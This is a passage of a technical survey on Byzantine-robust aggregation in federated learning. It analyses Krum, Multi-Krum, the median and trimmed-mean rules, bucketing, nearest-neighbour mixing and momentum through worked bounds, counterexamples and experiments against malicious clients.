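Their proof divides the clients into three groups. Each client in the first group of f has a loss with its minimum at a point z, and each client in the second group of f has an equally curved loss with its minimum at zero. The remaining n−2f clients have an almost flat loss. If the second group is Byzantine, the best model for the honest clients is close to z. If the first group is Byzantine, the best model for the honest clients is zero. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it must make a large error in at least one of them.

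The formula comes from how much the assumption lets honest clients differ. If the group at z is honest and the flat losses have zero gradient, the variance of the honest gradients is (n−2f)/f times the squared length of their average. The assumption therefore allows this case when B² ≥ (n−2f)/f, or equivalently f/n ≥ 1/(2+B²). With 100 clients and ten attackers, this requires B² ≥ 8.

Allouah and colleagues also trained a logistic regression model, a simple linear classifier, on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit. Between one and nine Byzantine clients sent gradients with the sign reversed. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each update with its neighbours, before applying Krum, the trimmed mean or one of the two medians. All four combinations failed to converge once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine. This fits a breakdown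 point below one half but doesn't confirm the formula, because the theorem covers the worst possible losses and every algorithm, and the experiment tested only four related methods on one dataset.

When training is possible, the error depends on both constants. If κB² < 1, the squared gradient length, averaged over a long run, is at most

κG² / (1 − κB²)

The term κB² also slows convergence. When κ has the smallest value possible for any rule, f/(n−2f), the condition κB² < 1 becomes f/n < 1/(2+B²), which matches the breakdown point exactly.

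Krum's coefficient is so large that the theorem applies only when B² is small. With 100 clients and f = 10, the 2026 bound of 6.56 requires B² < 0.15. For Multi-Krum with m = 90, the published bound allows B² up to 0.38 and the tightened one up to 1.1. The general formula for convex losses always gives B² ≥ 1, because L_max ≥ μ, so Krum's bound never meets the condition when B² comes from that formula. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for Krum on such problems without a smaller estimate of B² or an extra step such as nearest-neighbour mixing, though this doesn't show that Krum fails on them.

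### Setting f too low or too high

The bounds so far assume that exactly f clients are Byzantine, but the server has to guess that number. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, study what happens when the guess is wrong. Let b be the true number of Byzantine clients and f the number the server sets the rule to tolerate.

If f is lower than the number of attackers, a rule may have no guarantee at all. Chen and colleagues prove that for any f there is a rule that is robust against f attackers but has no finite coefficient against more. Their example is the trimmed mean. If more than f attackers send huge values and the server drops only the f largest, at least one huge value remains in the average. Chen and colleagues also construct training problems on which the model then diverges from any starting point.

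This result shows that some rules fail. It doesn't cover Krum, but Krum can fail too. Suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, three attackers send −10, −65 and −65, and the server has set f to 0. Each score in the original rule then covers five neighbours. Each honest update's score must include its squared distances to −10 and one of the −65s, so it is above 4,400. The update −10 scores about 3,510, so Krum selects it. The attackers can scale up their values without limit.

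Setting f to 1 or 2 would prevent this attack. The original rule can fail in this way once there are at least three more attackers than f. If there are only one or two more, and fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine, an honest client's score has to include at most one attacker's update, the nearest one, so attackers farther away can't raise it. Krum therefore has a small margin for error in f that the trimmed mean lacks.

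If f is too high, the rule still works, but less accurately. Chen and colleagues prove that any rule robust against f attackers keeps its coefficient when there are fewer, but that the coefficient can't be lower than

f / (n − b − f)

A robust rule must return the common vector whenever n−f clients agree exactly, so it then ignores the remaining f clients, even if they are honest and have different data. With 100 honest clients, the minimum is 0.11 for f = 10 and 0.67 for f = 40. The error of a training run has a similar minimum, fG²/(n−b−f), and overestimating f raises it more when clients differ more.

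For Krum, Chen and colleagues extend the three-step bound, giving a coefficient of 6(n−b)/(n−b−f). With 100 honest clients, the coefficient rises from 6.7 at f = 10 to 10 at f = 40, a modest increase because it is large to begin with. In the earlier example of ten honest clients in groups of six and four, with the groups' gradients a distance D apart and f = 2, the coefficient is 7.5 and the heterogeneity is 0.24D². Without sampling noise, the bound therefore allows a squared error of up to 1.8D². Krum's actual squared error was 0.16D², less than a tenth of that.

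Chen and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, using the trimmed mean against attackers that sent random noise. A lower Dirichlet parameter α means more uneven data.

| Byzantine clients | Setting f | Accuracy, α = 0.1 | Accuracy, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| 0 | 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% |
| 0 | 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% |
| 4 | 3 | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 54.6% | 75.8% |
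| 4 | 7 | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Setting f too high lowered accuracy by about two percentage points when clients had similar data and by up to 22 points when their data were very uneven. Underestimating the number of attackers by one ruined training in both cases. The larger loss from overestimating f on uneven data matches the theory, but the collapse at f = 3 applies specifically to the trimmed mean. With f = 3, Krum's scores would not have to include any attacker's update, so this experiment is weak evidence about how Krum behaves when f is slightly too low.

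## Counterexamples and lower bounds

An upper bound limits a rule's worst-case error, but the actual worst case may be much smaller. A constructed example gives a lower bound, because the worst-case error is at least the rule's error on that example's client updates. Krum fails on some of these examples even without an attacker.

### Failure without an attacker

Karimireddy and colleagues describe an example in which an odd number of honest clients hold the values −1 and +1 alternately. The mean is close to 0, but Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all return −1 or +1.

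Of 21 clients, eleven hold −1 and ten hold +1, so the mean is about −0.05. A client that holds −1 has ten others at distance zero, while a client that holds +1 has only nine. For every f that Krum allows here, from 0 to 9, a −1 client's score is lower than a +1 client's by 4, the squared distance between the two groups, so Krum returns −1.

Suppose these clients train the one-number model from the test-score example, with loss ½(x − z)². When the model's value is x, eleven clients send x + 1 and ten send x − 1. The distance between the two groups doesn't depend on x, so Krum returns x + 1 in every round and training settles at −1, where that update is zero. There, the average gradient of all 21 clients is −0.95. Its square, 0.91, is almost as large as the heterogeneity G², which is 1.00. Plain averaging would settle at −0.05, the correct answer.

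The server needs a value near 0, and no client holds one. The same problem occurs in larger models. If each of ten clients holds images of a single digit, the gradient from the client with the sevens pushes the model toward answering "seven", and only the average of all ten pushes it toward telling the digits apart. If the ten gradients have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, their average has length 0.32 and each gradient is 0.95 away from it, so any single client's gradient is a poor substitute for the average.

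As with the earlier groups of six and four clients, Krum tends to select from the same group in every round, so the model learns little from the other clients' data. When Karimireddy and colleagues used training data with far fewer examples of some digits than others, the model trained with Krum learned roughly the two or three most common digits, even with no attacker present.

### How small the robustness coefficient can be

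The ten clients with one digit each also give a lower bound on the robustness coefficient κ\*, the largest possible ratio between a rule's squared error and the variance V of the honest updates. Their updates are all equally far apart, so each one's squared distance from the average is exactly V. If f Byzantine clients copy honest updates, any rule that returns one of its inputs still has a squared error of V. Its κ\* is therefore at least 1 in any model with as many parameters as clients, even if f is zero.

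Bareilles and colleagues construct a worse case for Krum. With 100 clients and f = 10, let 49 honest clients send 1, let 41 honest clients send 0, and let the ten Byzantine clients also send 0. The zeros are now the larger group, 51 against 49, so Krum returns 0. The honest average is 49/90 ≈ 0.54. The squared error is 0.296 and V is 0.248, which gives a ratio of 1.20. For any even n, the same construction gives

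κ\* ≥ (n−2)/(n−2f+2)

and for odd n the bound is (n−1)/(n−2f+1). Bareilles and colleagues state this for the variant with the extra neighbour, but the original 2017 rule also returns 0 here, so the bound holds for both.

With f = 0 and n = 100 the bound is 0.96, so Krum's coefficient stays near 1 when there are no attackers and the server expects none, whereas a plain average would have no error. The variant's coefficient can be computed exactly in this case. Each score covers all the updates, so the lowest score belongs to the update nearest the plain average. That update's squared distance from the average can't exceed V, so κ\* is at most 1, and a split into two equal groups reaches 1. The general upper bound from the previous section gives 5.83 for the same case, nearly six times the exact value.

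For Multi-Krum with m = n−f, Bareilles and colleagues prove

κ\* ≥ 4f/(n−2f)

provided that n > 3f. Again take 100 clients and f = 10. Ten honest clients send −1, eighty send 0, and the ten attackers send a value just below 1. The attackers are slightly closer to the zeros than the honest clients at −1 are, so they have slightly lower scores. Multi-Krum keeps 90 updates, and it drops the ten honest ones at −1. It returns 0.11 instead of the honest average of −0.11. The squared error is half of V, so the coefficient is at least 0.50. The attackers do harm twice: their own updates enter the average, and they push out the honest clients whose updates would have balanced them.

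This bound covers only m = n−f. For smaller m, the construction with 49 ones and 51 zeros is more damaging. All 51 zeros have the same low score, so for any m up to 51, Multi-Krum averages only zeros and returns 0, as Krum does. Its coefficient is then at least 1.20. Averaging a few low-scoring vectors reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't correct a bias toward the larger group until m exceeds that group's size.

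In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues prove the earlier limit of f/(n−2f) for every rule, using an example where n−f clients send 0 and the other f send 1. If the clients that sent 0 are the honest ones, V is zero and a robust rule must return 0. But the f clients that sent 1 may be honest, and f of those that sent 0 may be attackers. The inputs are the same, so the rule still returns 0, while the honest average is f/(n−f). The ratio of squared error to V is then exactly f/(n−2f).

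The table gives the range in which each coefficient must lie for 100 clients. The upper ends are the bounds from the previous section, using the tightened bound for Multi-Krum.

| Rule | f = 1 | f = 10 | f = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.0 to 5.9 | 1.2 to 6.6 | 2.3 to 10.2 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n−f | 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Any rule | at least 0.01 | at least 0.125 | at least 0.75 |

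At f = 10, Krum's upper bound is 5.5 times its lower bound. For Multi-Krum, the ratio is 5.2 with the upper bound of 2.6 that Bareilles and colleagues published in February 2026, and 1.8 with the tightened upper bound. Multi-Krum is certainly better than Krum at f = 1 and f = 10, because its whole range lies below Krum's. At f = 30 the ranges overlap, so the bounds don't show which rule is better.

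The coefficients of both medians, like Krum's, do not shrink to zero as attackers become rare. In an example from Allouah and colleagues, half the honest clients send −1, while the other half and all the attackers send 1. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all return 1, although the honest average is 0. All three therefore have coefficients of at least 1 when the number of honest clients is even, and of at least 1/3 in every case. The coefficients of the trimmed mean and of Multi-Krum with m = n−f shrink in proportion to f/n.

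### The error that no method avoids

A server might hope to escape these limits by observing clients over many rounds. Allouah and colleagues rule this out, building on a theorem by Karimireddy and colleagues. If a training method tolerates f Byzantine clients for every set of smooth losses with heterogeneity G², its final squared gradient length can't always be smaller than a constant times

(f/n) · G²

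The limit doesn't depend on the number of rounds or on how many gradients the clients compute, so longer training and larger batches don't help.

*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this form by comparing situations that look identical to the server, as the earlier proof of the breakdown point does. One group of f clients has a loss with its minimum at some point z, another group of f has its minimum at −z, and everyone else has a minimum at zero. The best model is zero if all the clients are honest, but if the group at −z is Byzantine, the best model for the others lies toward z.

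Their comparison gives a limit of f/(n−f) · G²/8 when all the losses are equally curved. A slightly different comparison gives a larger one. Suppose 100 hospitals train the model that guesses a typical test score, and ten of them may be Byzantine. Eighty have a mean score of 52.9, ten have a mean 14.4 points higher, and ten have a mean 14.4 points lower. If the high group is fake, the correct guess for the honest hospitals is 51.3. If the low group is fake, it is 54.5. In both cases the honest hospitals have a G² of 20.5, the same as for Brussels, Greifswald and Prague. The server can do no better than guess 52.9, which is off by 1.6 points in either case, a squared error of 2.6, or 0.125 · G². In general this argument gives f/(n−2f) · G², the same multiple of the spread as in the bound on κ\*.

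Nothing the hospitals send shows which group is fake, so the server would need outside information, such as an audit of their records.

Krum's error is larger than this unavoidable error. If 49 honest clients hold the number 1, 41 hold 0, and ten attackers pretend to hold 0, training with Krum settles at 0, where the squared gradient length is 1.2 · G². No method can guarantee less than 0.125 · G² with these numbers of clients. The gap widens with fewer attackers, because the lower bound falls to zero as f does, while Krum's error can remain close to G², as the example with −1 and +1 shows. No method can avoid an error proportional to f/n when there are attackers and the honest clients differ, but the rest of Krum's error comes from returning a single update.

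Both the unavoidable error and Krum's share of it vanish if the honest clients' differences vanish at the best model. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach zero gradient despite attackers. Their assumption is like the one in the previous section, which lets differences grow with the average gradient, but with G = 0. Very large models may come close to meeting this condition because they can fit every client's examples at once. As training proceeds, the honest updates shrink together, which leaves attackers less room. The theorem limits how fast the differences may grow and requires an aggregation rule whose error is proportional to f/n, so it doesn't apply to Krum alone. It also doesn't apply to the test-score problem, because the hospitals' best guesses differ.

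### Copies of an honest update

The attackers in several of these constructions only repeat what some honest clients send. Karimireddy and colleagues generalized this into an attack they call mimic. All the Byzantine clients choose one honest client and send copies of its update in every round. Every vector the server receives then matches an honest client's update, so no filter based on the updates' values can reject the copies without also rejecting the original.

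Copying an honest client's update lowers that client's Krum score. Suppose that five of 25 clients are Byzantine, that the 20 honest updates all lie at the same distance D from one another, and that the Byzantine clients all copy the same honest client. Each score sums the squared distances to the 18 nearest neighbours. The copied client has five neighbours at distance zero, so its score is 13D², while every other honest client scores 18D². Krum therefore selects the copied client or one of its copies in every round, and the model learns from only one of the 20 honest clients, which the attackers choose.

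Plain averaging has a much smaller squared error under this attack, 0.04 · V compared with V for Krum. The copies give the chosen client six of the 25 shares, which moves the average a fifth of the way from the honest average toward that client. On MNIST images sorted by digit, Krum also lost far more accuracy than plain averaging under the same attack.

The copying attack depends on differences between clients, so it achieves almost nothing when all clients have the same data. Krum still returns an honest update with the usual sampling noise, and the average of these updates over many rounds points in the right direction.

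### Room created by noise and dimension

An update without sampling noise can have the best score even if it is some distance from the centre. Inner product manipulation exploits this weakness, and attackers can also use it to move the model in a direction they choose.

For a large model, where squared distances stay close to their expected values, the amount of room is easy to calculate. Suppose the honest clients have identical data, and all f attackers send the true gradient plus the same displacement of length δ. An attacker's score covers f−1 accomplices at distance zero and n−2f−1 honest updates, each at a squared distance of σ² + δ². An honest client's score, once δ is at least σ, covers n−f−2 other honest updates at a squared distance of 2σ². The attackers have the lower score as long as

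δ² < σ² · (n−3)/(n−2f−1)

A single attacker can therefore be displaced by up to σ. With 100 clients, 10 attackers can be displaced by 1.1σ, 30 by 1.6σ and 48 by 5.7σ.

If the noise has the same standard deviation in every coordinate, σ is √d times that value. How far attackers can deviate therefore grows with √d, as *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* pointed out in 2018. Attackers can concentrate all of this deviation in one parameter, a weakness that Bulyan is meant to limit.

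The dependence on dimension isn't unique to Krum. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) restates Krum's original noise condition with the dimension d written out. The gradient must be longer than a multiplier times √d times the noise in one coordinate. The paper's conditions for the geometric and coordinate-wise medians have the same form. For 20 clients and f = 4, the multipliers are 9.5 for Krum, 10.7 for the geometric median and 4 for the coordinate-wise median. Comparing each parameter separately prevents attackers from concentrating a large displacement in one of them, but small shifts in every parameter can still add up.

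Differences between clients' data also let attackers displace the aggregate. If the honest updates are all about equally far apart, the same calculation holds with σ² + G² in place of σ². Larger batches shrink σ² but not G², so with 100 clients and ten attackers the displacement can still reach about 1.1G.

### Errors spread across coordinates

Krum's guarantees assume that at most f clients' updates contain wrong values. Xie and colleagues consider a looser model in which any update can contain wrong values, as long as there are at most f of them in each coordinate. This could happen if someone altered a few values in each message between the clients and the server.

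Suppose 100 clients train a model with at least 100 parameters, and an attacker corrupts one value in each client's update, choosing a different coordinate each time. Every coordinate still has at least 99 correct values, but any rule that returns one of its inputs returns an update with a wrong value, which the attacker can make arbitrarily large. Xie and colleagues prove that no such rule is resilient in this setting, and they list Krum as a special case. Multi-Krum also fails, because every update it averages contains a wrong value.

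The coordinate-wise median works here because 99 of the values in each coordinate are good. Xie and colleagues prove resilience for the median and for a rule that averages the values nearest to it, as long as fewer than half of the values in every coordinate are wrong and the noise is small enough. Plain averaging fails. The example doesn't contradict Krum's guarantee, because all 100 clients would count as Byzantine under the usual definition. But it does mean Krum is better suited to systems where whole machines fail or turn hostile than to systems where individual numbers go wrong.

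### Replacing one honest client

Krum's output can also change abruptly when one honest client's update changes. Xiang and colleagues give an example with five clients and f = 1. Each update has length C and sits at one of two opposite points, 2C apart. With three clients at one point and two at the other, Krum returns the point with three. If one of those three honest clients is replaced by a client whose update is at the other point, the majority switches and Krum's output moves by 2C.

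This jump of 2C is the largest possible when every update has length at most C. In the same five-client example, the plain average would move by only 0.4C and the trimmed mean by at most 0.67C, but both medians also flip. With 100 clients and f = 10, the limits for the average and trimmed mean fall to 0.02C and 0.025C, because each client's influence on them shrinks as the number of clients grows. Krum's limit stays at 2C.

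This matters for user-level differential privacy, which hides whether any particular client took part. The server adds random noise in proportion to the largest change that one client can cause. With 100 clients and f = 10, Krum would need 80 times as much noise as the trimmed mean. The noise has to cover the worst case, even if the clients rarely form two groups of nearly equal size.

### When plain averaging does better

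Averaging fails immediately against a client that can send anything, but real attackers may have less power. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies clients that follow the training procedure exactly but hold examples with wrong labels. For instance, a user who marks spam emails as legitimate corrupts a spam filter's training data without touching the software.

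A wrong label can change a gradient by only a limited amount. Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest average, and let δ now be the share of clients that are poisoned. If clients use all their data, the plain average differs from the honest average by at most δA, because the poisoned clients contribute only that share of it. Peng and colleagues prove that the squared gradient length, averaged over a long run, is then at most of order δ²A². The bound holds for any δ below one, even if most clients are poisoned.

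The training-error bound for robust rules depends on ξ, the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest average. A rule is ρ-robust if its error is at most ρ times the largest such distance among the honest updates. Its training error is then at most of order ρ²ξ². The bound for averaging is of order δ²A² with the same constant, where δ is the fraction of poisoned clients and A is the limit on how far their gradients can be from the honest average. No rule can have ρ below δ/(1−2δ) while that ratio is less than 1. With a tenth of the clients poisoned, ρ is at least 0.125, so averaging has the smaller bound whenever A is below 1.25ξ.

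Peng and colleagues also prove that, without knowing which clients are poisoned, no method can guarantee an error below the order of δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ². This is consistent with the earlier limit of (f/n)G², because ξ measures the most unusual client, while G² is an average over all clients. If a small share δ of clients is far from the rest, ξ² is about G²/δ, so δ²ξ² is about δG².

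Averaging is therefore as good as any method, up to a constant factor, when A is of the same order as ξ. For softmax regression, a linear classifier for several classes, Peng and colleagues show that this holds when each honest client has data from a single class that no other honest client has, and the poisoned clients' inputs are of similar size. In that case the bounds compare as follows.

| Rule | Order of the training error |
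|---|---|
| Plain average | δ²ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1−2δ)² |
| Centred clipping | δξ² |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1−3δ)² |

FABA repeatedly discards the update furthest from the current average. When few clients are poisoned, the bounds for FABA and the trimmed mean are close to the bound for plain averaging. With 40% of clients poisoned, the trimmed mean's bound is 25 times that of plain averaging.

The comparison doesn't include Krum or the medians. The general theorem does cover Krum, because a finite κ implies a finite ρ. But Krum's ρ is at least 1, because when the honest clients split evenly between −1 and 1, its error equals the largest distance from an honest client to the honest mean. With a tenth of the clients poisoned, averaging therefore has a smaller bound than Krum until A exceeds 10ξ. A smaller bound for averaging doesn't prove that Krum does worse in any particular training run,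 but in the example of 21 clients with −1 and +1, averaging reaches the right answer and Krum doesn't.

The advantage of averaging depends on A being bounded. Peng and colleagues prove a bound on A for softmax regression with non-negative inputs, such as pixel values, and measure A during training for neural networks. But an attacker who controls what a client sends, not just its labels, can make A arbitrarily large, and plain averaging then has no guarantee.

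## Proofs that averaging before selection helps

Krum returns a single client's update, which can be far from the honest average when clients' data differ. Plain averaging avoids this, but one attacker can ruin the result. Pre-aggregation is a compromise in which the server averages the updates in groups and then runs Krum on the averages. Krum still returns one of its inputs, but each input now reflects several clients' data. The two main forms are bucketing, which uses random groups, and nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each update with those closest to it. Clients can also average their own gradients over several rounds, which reduces sampling noise.

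### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing. In every round, the server shuffles the n updates, splits them into groups of s, averages each group and runs Krum on the n/s averages. This also reduces the number of distances Krum computes, from 4,950 to 1,225 with 100 clients and groups of two.

In the earlier example, six of the ten honest clients have one population gradient and the other four have another at distance D. Ignoring sampling noise, Krum with f = 1 returns the majority's gradient in every round, which is 0.4D from the honest average. Shuffling the clients into pairs and averaging each pair gives five averages, each of which is the majority's gradient, the minority's, or the point halfway between. Krum then returns the halfway point in two thirds of all shuffles and the majority's gradient in the rest. This reduces the mean squared error from 0.16D² to 0.06D².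 Averaged over many rounds, the output is 0.07D from the honest average.

Bucketing works because it brings the honest inputs closer together. Let ρ² bound the expected squared distance between any two honest updates. Take two groups of s honest clients and pair each member of one with a member of the other. The difference between the group averages is the average of the s pairwise differences, each of which has an expected squared length of at most ρ². The inner product of any two of these differences is zero on average, because the shuffle is equally likely to place the members of a pair either way round, and swapping them flips the sign. The expected squared distance between the group averages is therefore at most sρ²/s² = ρ²/s.

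The randomness in this argument comes from the shuffle, so bucketing reduces the differences between clients as well as the sampling noise, while larger batches reduce only the sampling noise.

The drawback is that one Byzantine client spoils its whole group. If a fraction δ = f/n of the clients is Byzantine and each group has s clients, up to a fraction sδ of the groups may be spoiled. A random shuffle typically comes close to this worst case. With 100 clients, ten attackers and groups of two, it spoils 9.5 of the 50 groups on average, and the maximum is ten. According to Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, a rule that tolerates any share of attackers below a half may tolerate only a quarter after bucketing with s = 2.

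### The theorem for Krum with bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, for Byzantine shares below a quarter, the output of Krum with bucketing satisfies

E‖output − x̄‖² ≤ c · δ · ρ²

where x̄ is the honest average and the expectation covers both the shuffle and the sampling noise. The server chooses the largest s that keeps the share of spoiled groups, sδ, below a fixed limit under a quarter. When attackers are rarer, the groups can be larger and the error is smaller. Plain Krum's error doesn't shrink in this way.

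The limit of a quarter comes from one step of the proof. Let e be the squared distance from the selected group average to x̄. The proof scores each of the m group averages by its distances to the nearest three quarters of them, and uses the winner's low score to bound e. Each clean neighbour contributes one e to the total. For a spoiled neighbour, the proof uses an inequality that subtracts 2e. If b groups are spoiled, the total contains at least

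(3m/4 − b) − 2b = 3m/4 − 3b

copies of e, and this is positive only if fewer than a quarter of the groups are spoiled.

Krum itself doesn't need this limit. A squared distance is never negative, so the proof could count a spoiled neighbour as zero instead of −2e. Allouah and colleagues do this in their proof of plain Krum's coefficient, and that proof covers every share below a half.

The theorem also doesn't show that bucketing helps for shares between an eighth and a quarter. Groups of two could then exceed the limit, so the theorem sets s = 1, which means no bucketing.

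The constant c is at least 85, so with ten attackers among 100 clients the bound is at least 8.5ρ². When the honest updates are all about equally far apart, this is about 17V, where V is their variance. Plain Krum's bound is 6.56V.

A better constant follows from applying the three-step argument for plain Krum to the group averages. Averaged over shuffles, a clean group's average lies at a squared distance of at most V/s from x̄. With m = n/s groups, of which at most f are spoiled, the expected squared error is at most

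(√2+1)² · (m−f)/(m−2f) · V/s

for the variant of Krum that counts one more neighbour. With 100 clients, ten attackers and groups of two, this is 3.9V, which does improve on plain Krum. It also holds for larger shares, as long as fewer than half of the groups are spoiled.

### Unlucky shuffles

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing guarantees nothing in any single round. For every possible shuffle, there are updates that are identical within each bucket, so averaging them changes nothing. In the ten-client example, one shuffle in 21 pairs every client with a member of its own group. They argue that such rounds give attackers their best chance to do damage. Larger batches can't remove the randomness of the shuffle, which remains even when clients compute gradients on all their data.

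The theorem's guarantee holds in expectation, and the convergence proof adds up the expected squared errors over all training rounds, so a few rounds with bad shuffles make little difference. Attackers also send their updates before the server shuffles them, so they can't target the bad rounds unless they can predict the server's random numbers.

The damage in a bad round is also limited. The three-step argument still works for the unluckiest shuffle, because averaging can't push the clean groups much further from x̄ than their members were. With 100 clients, ten attackers and groups of two, the argument gives a bound of 8.7V, compared with 3.9V on average and 6.56V for plain Krum. Bucketing therefore improves the average round but weakens the guarantee for the worst one, and that weaker guarantee matters more when training is short.

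### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing to avoid the dependence on chance. The server replaces each update with the average of the n−f updates nearest to it, including itself, and then runs Krum on the n mixed updates. Finding the neighbours takes O(n²d) time, the same order as Krum.

In the ten-client example with f = 1, each mixed update averages nine of the ten original updates. Each of the majority's mixed updates includes three minority updates, so it lies a third of the way toward the minority's gradient. Krum returns one of these, which is 0.07D from the honest average. Mixing reaches this point in every round, whereas bucketing reaches it only on average.

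Mixing also weakens the copying attack. In the earlier example with five Byzantine clients among 25, plain Krum returns the copied update, with a squared error of V. After mixing, each input to Krum is the average of 20 of the 25 vectors, and at most six of those 20 can be the copied update or its copies. The squared error is then at most 0.08V, whichever input Krum selects.

The guarantee is that if a rule has robustness coefficient κ, meaning that its squared error is at most κV, then the same rule after mixing has a coefficient of at most

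κ′ = 8f(κ+1)/(n−f)

The proof first compares an honest client's mixed update with x̄. Both are averages of n−f updates, and at most f of the updates in one are missing from the other, so their difference has at most 2f terms after the shared updates cancel. Any Byzantine update in the mix is at least as close to the client's own update as the honest update it displaces. The squared distance from the mixed update to x̄ is therefore at most 4f/(n−f) times the average squared distance from the client's update to the honest updates.

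Averaged over all honest clients, that last distance is 2V, so the average squared distance from the mixed honest updates to x̄ is at most 8f/(n−f) · V. This average is the sum of the variance of the mixed updates around their own average and the squared distance from that average to x̄. The second part is a bias, which arises because mixing can shift the honest average toward the attackers. Krum's error relative to the mixed average is at most κ times the variance. Adding the bias, Krum's error relative to x̄ is at most κ+1 times the sum of the two parts.

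If f = 0, every mixed update equals the plain average, so Krum returns the plain average too, and κ′ is zero.

### Testing the constants

With κ′ in place of κ, the error that remains after a long training run is proportional to (f/n)G², the same order as the error that no method can avoid. Allouah and colleagues therefore call the combination optimal, provided that f stays below n/2 by at least a fixed fraction of n. The practical benefit depends on the constants, so the table gives upper bounds on the squared error, in multiples of V, for 100 clients. It uses the coefficient from Bareilles and colleagues for Krum and a group size suited to each f for bucketing.

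| Attackers f | Plain Krum | Bucketing, average shuffle | Bucketing, unluckiest shuffle | Nearest-neighbour mixing | Minimum for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 0.39 (s = 20) | 9.6 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 1.7 (s = 5) | 11.1 | 3.0 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 3.9 (s = 2) | 8.7 | 6.7 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 7.8 | 8.7 (s = 2) | 23.3 | 17.5 | 0.33 |

With one attacker, mixing lowers the bound by a factor of ten. With ten attackers, it makes the bound slightly worse. Wang and colleagues give the condition for mixing to improve a rule's bound:

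f/n < κ/(8 + 9κ)

For Krum, this means at most nine Byzantine clients out of 100. The right-hand side never exceeds 1/9, so the formula can't be used to show a benefit for any rule once more than a ninth of the clients are Byzantine.

This is a limit of the bound, and mixing can still help beyond it. In the earlier example with 49 honest clients at 1 and everyone else, including the ten attackers, at 0, plain Krum has a squared error of 1.20V. Mixing moves the clients at 0 to 0.43 and those at 1 to 0.54. Krum then returns 0.43 while the honest average is 0.54, so the squared error falls to 0.05V. No rule can guarantee an error below 0.125V, so some other example must be worse, but the true coefficient is probably far below 6.7. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, mixing still helped several rules when 30% of the clients were Byzantine.

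A bound of optimal order stays within a constant factor of the best possible bound. For Krum with mixing, that factor is between 47 and 55 for every f below n/2. Plain Krum's bound is about 577 times the best possible bound when one client in 100 is Byzantine, and 52 times when ten are. Optimal order guarantees that the error shrinks in proportion as attackers become rarer, but not that the error is small, or smaller than plain Krum's at a given number of attackers.

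In the example of estimating a typical test score, suppose that 99 honest hospitals differ as much as Brussels, Greifswald and Prague do (G² = 20.5), and that one more hospital is Byzantine. If the hospitals use all their data, Krum with mixing settles at most 3.4 points from the right guess, compared with a bound of 11.0 points for plain Krum. The unavoidable error is about 0.5 points. With ten attackers, both bounds are between 11 and 12 points, and the unavoidable error is 1.6 points.

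The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum with m = n−f achieve the optimal order without mixing. Mixing never improves the tightened bound for Multi-Krum, because κ is already too small to meet the condition above. Allouah and colleagues found that mixing still improves the trimmed mean's accuracy considerably in experiments, and suggest that an average-case rather than worst-case analysis might explain why.

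The benefit also depends on a good estimate of f. If the server sets f = 10 and only one client is Byzantine, each mixed update leaves out ten clients, at least nine of them honest, and the formula gives a bound of 6.7 instead of the 0.56 it would give for f = 1.

### Client momentum

Bucketing and mixing average updates from different clients in the same round. Momentum, the running average of its own gradients that a client can send, works across rounds instead. It gives the newest gradient a weight of 1−β and each older one β times the weight of the next. Clients draw fresh batches in each round, so their sampling errors partly cancel, and after many rounds the noise variance settles at

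σ² · (1−β)/(1+β)

which is σ²/19 for β = 0.9 and σ²/199 for β = 0.99. The gap between two clients' population gradients remains. For Brussels and Prague with batches of ten patients, momentum with β = 0.9 cuts the noise part of the expected squared distance from 47 to 2.5 and leaves the 119 that comes from the gap.

Momentum reduces noise, which limits how far attackers can shift Krum's output. With identical data and a large model, ten attackers among 100 clients can shift it by 1.1σ without momentum, but only by about 0.25σ with momentum at β = 0.9. When clients' data aren't identical, attackers can still exploit the differences between clients. Momentum also makes Krum more certain to favor the majority, as larger batches do, so it doesn't replace bucketing or mixing.

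The averaging has to happen before the server runs Krum. If the server instead averaged Krum's outputs over several rounds, Krum would still choose among noisy updates in each round, and an attack that exploits the noise could succeed every time.

The price of momentum is delay. Older gradients come from earlier versions of the model, so the momentum lags behind the current gradient. The gradient of a smooth loss changes little over a small step, so smaller steps make old gradients more useful. The theorem by Allouah and colleagues therefore ties β to the step size γ:

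β = √(1 − 24γL)

where L is the smoothness constant of the loss. For small steps, the noise variance left in the momentum is about 6γLσ², and in long runs of T rounds γ is proportional to 1/√T.

Wang and colleagues quote a later version of the theorem that allows for batches of any size. Suppose the server returns the model x̂ from a randomly chosen round. If T is large enough and the aggregation rule has coefficient κ, then

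E‖∇f(x̂)‖² ≤ 36κG² + 144σ · √( (3κ + 1/h) · L · (f(x₀) − f\*) / T )

where h is the number of honest clients, f(x₀) the initial loss and f\* the lowest possible one. The second term contains the sampling noise, and four times as many rounds halve it. Batches four times as large have the same effect, because they halve σ. The first term contains the differences between clients and doesn't depend on T.

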